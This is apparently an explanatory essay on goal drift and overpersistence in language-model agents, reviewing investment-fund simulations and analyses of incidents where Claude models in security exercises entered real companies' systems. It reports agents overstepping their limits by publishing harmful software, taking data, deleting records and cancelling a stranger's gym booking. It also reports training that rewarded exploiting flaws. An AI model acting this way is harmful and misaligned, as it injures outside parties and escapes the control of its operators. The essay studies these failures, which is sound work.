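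That doesn't rule out language-model agents having goals. The robot Shakey's plans were in a separate computer that controlled the vehicle by radio. But Shakey's software stored the goal separately from the facts about the world, and nothing the robot did could change it. A language model gets its goal and the record of its actions as one text, and both influence what it writes next. A long record of doing one thing can therefore weaken the effect of a short instruction to do another.

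### A fund manager that loses its goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents under this kind of competition for "goal drift", the tendency to depart from an original goal over time. In their simulation, a model managed a fictional investment fund and had to either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The goals conflicted because the researchers had sorted the companies into a group that suited one goal and a group that suited the other. In each simulated quarter, the agent read its messages, looked up information and traded. Some messages put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, for example with the argument that a change of strategy would help pension funds, but none contained an instruction to change its goal.

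The researchers scored drift as the share of its money that the agent invested in the right companies without pressure, minus the share it invested in them under pressure. If the shares were 80% and 60%, the score was 0.2.

The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions simply stated the goal of maximising profits, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. With the emissions goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. All the models drifted much less when the instructions added that this was their "one and only goal".

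It isn't clear that the agents did anything wrong when the instructions were weaker. A human manager told to maximise profits, who then kept getting letters about pollution, might also buy some cleaner companies. Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agent could do the same.

A second experiment is more informative because the instructions required a change of course. The agent's overall goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to pursue profits until the fund met a condition, such as reaching a given size. It then had to switch back and sell its shares in polluting companies. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), though it sometimes failed to sell the old ones. The other models were also worse at selling the wrong shares than at buying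 the right ones.

The agents may have drifted because their instructions were by then far back in the text. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The more of these replies the record contained, the more the agents drifted, which suggests they were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers treat this as only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

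### Drift that one model inherits from another

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, using the stricter kind of instructions. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the models drifted in 30 steps of pressure.

The researchers then changed the model partway through the job. After GPT-4o mini had run the fund for 30 steps and drifted, a newer model took over with the same instructions and GPT-4o mini's record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted when they worked alone, continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

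In a harder version, the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and ten more failing to switch back properly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten steps. Most of the others identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Unclear instructions caused some of these failures. GPT-5-mini drifted when the instructions didn't specify that its existing shares counted as part of the budget, and stopped when they did.

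Menon and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the model and its record but changing the goal. After the model had spent 15 steps maximising profits, they rewrote its original instructions to require lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on maximising profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting also switched in most runs. For the models that didn't switch, the record would have been a better predictor of their trades than the goal in their instructions.

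The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged it to put the sickest first. Nearly all the newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. An agent that drifted here would have treated the sickest patients sooner, which would have been better than keeping to its goal. A drift score doesn't capture this because it measures only how closely an agent keeps to its assigned goal.

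### Agents that went into real systems

An agent can also pursue its goal too persistently. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) repeats media reports about an agent in Australia whose user wanted a place in an early-morning gym class. The agent reportedly broke into the gym's system and removed another person's reservation, which the user hadn't intended.

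We know much more about four incidents that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). All began as security exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information, called a flag, on a target machine. The instructions didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours, Claude models got into real organisations' systems.

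| Model | What stood in its way | How it described the outside systems | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeated obstacles to the plan it had chosen | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically | A replica of the internet, with targets for other contestants | It recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag on the intended target | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
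| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut itself off from its target | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most serious. The model published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded people's data and deleted some records.

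The early version of Opus 4.6 identified that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake. It tried to give up seven more times. Much of the persistence here came from the program, which kept calling the model despite these attempts. Meanwhile, the model kept looking for the flag, eventually on somebody else's machine.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

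### What the models took to be real or permitted

The incidents have four main explanations. The models may have been pursuing the flag, as instructed. They may have misunderstood what was real or what they were allowed to do. Training may have given them a habit of finishing tasks by any available route. Or they may have had some aim of their own. The first three can be true at once, since a model can pursue an assigned task out of habit while misunderstanding its limits.

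Anthropic's original account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), blamed a misunderstanding and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers had since edited the saved records at important points and rerun the models from there to see what changed.

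Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that it was on the real internet. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's output had clearly described only 1% that way.

Mistaking the internet for a simulation doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. When the model was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added stronger signs that the system was real. In 88% of runs, up from about 11%, the model then wrote that the system might be real, but it still went outside the exercise about 45% of the time. When a line in the record stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

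Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, so the researchers also tested whether permission mattered:

| What the researchers added | Runs in which it acted against the company | Runs in which it did more than read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

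A misunderstanding about permission explains Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well, but the misunderstanding was careless. The model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it always admitted that nobody had.

Reminders affected Mythos 5 only briefly. It never stopped without one. When the text ended with a reminder limiting it to the systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time. That fell to 55% after one turn of its own activity and to 40% after three. This resembles goal drift, where an agent's record of its own behaviour also influenced it more than an instruction did. Unlike the fund managers, which lost their goal this way, Mythos 5 still pursued its goal but no longer kept to the limits on how to do so.

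The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but that may have been luck. When the researchers ran it again from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about 43% of runs would stop within a hundred. But if the model would keep going in most runs regardless, the figure might stay near 5.5% however long they lasted. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

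The same model's behavior changed much more when the researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. It then gave up within four turns in every run that began with it discovering that its target was gone. A single-minded agent, in Rao and Georgeff's sense, would do the same. This is also some evidence against a separate aim, because a model that wanted access to outside systems for its own purposes would have had a reason not to stop.

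### A habit of finishing the task

A reward for completed tasks can strengthen any behaviour that completes them, just as the reward for the coin strengthened moving right. Anthropic has some direct evidence that training affected how its models responded to impossible tasks. It designed training tasks with a real obstacle, in which a model earned reward only by accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. When researchers trained another version from the same halfway point with more tasks of this kind, it was less inclined to explain away inconvenient evidence. It averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

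In another experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged it to earn reward by exploiting flaws. They then gave it an exercise it could complete only by attacking another company in a simulation. It attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models they tested did.

These comparisons show that training can make such behaviour more or less likely, but not what went wrong with Mythos 5. Anthropic found milder examples of the same biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes, and the rate didn't rise as training went on. Many training tasks take place in simulations, which may also have made the models too ready to conclude that they were in one.

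### How newer models behave

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by crossing a boundary, the rates were 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1.

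The rates in the first test are hard to apply to real situations. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the two newer models caused severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that behaves badly only in simulations would be less worrying if it could reliably tell when it was in one, but the incidents show that Claude models couldn't.

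### Before claiming that a model intended it

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring hidden aims too quickly. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system would covertly pursue goals its makers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim would learn to make sentences, but when he reviewed the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

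Summerfield and colleagues argue that some AI studies prompt the behaviour they report. Researchers may tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs, give it a conflicting instruction, and then interpret its wavering as resistance to human control. Similar wavering would not be alarming if the model had been told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another was better. Researchers should therefore state a hypothesis in advance, count how often the behaviour occurs, and include a control condition that could reveal a more ordinary explanation, such as following instructions.

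Some of the researchers they criticise think the criticism is too broad. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Sören Mindermann, who worked on a well-known experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee. He says the criticisms apply less widely than a quick reading suggests, and that AI is changing so fast that researchers need quick exploration as well as rigorous experiments.

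Controls matter more for some claims than for others. A single documented case refutes the claim that a model never breaks into real systems, and the Claude incidents are such cases. We need controls to find out why a model broke in or how often to expect it. Anthropic used edited records as controls, and they changed its explanation.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models as if they had intentions. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. But a model with access to real tools has real effects even when it is playing a part. If the part consistently involves pursuing a flag, attributing that goal to the model helps us predict what it will do, whatever we conclude about its intentions.

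By this standard, there is good evidence that the models were pursuing the flag and very little that they had another aim. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts by the models to hide what they had done. It was assessing its own products, but it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to investigate the incidents. In a different setting, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case.

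The most suspicious evidence comes from a tool Anthropic used to translate Mythos 5's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool described them as real. The tool's descriptions can be false. Even if these were accurate, they would show that the model had doubts it didn't express, which isn't the same as having a different goal.

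A more direct test for another goal would be to give the model the flag halfway through an exercise, in a properly isolated copy of the environment. If it had been breaking into outside systems only to find the flag, it should stop. If it continued, the assigned task would no longer explain why, and researchers could then try to determine whether it had a secret aim or was just continuing what it had started, as Mythos 5 did despite its reminders.
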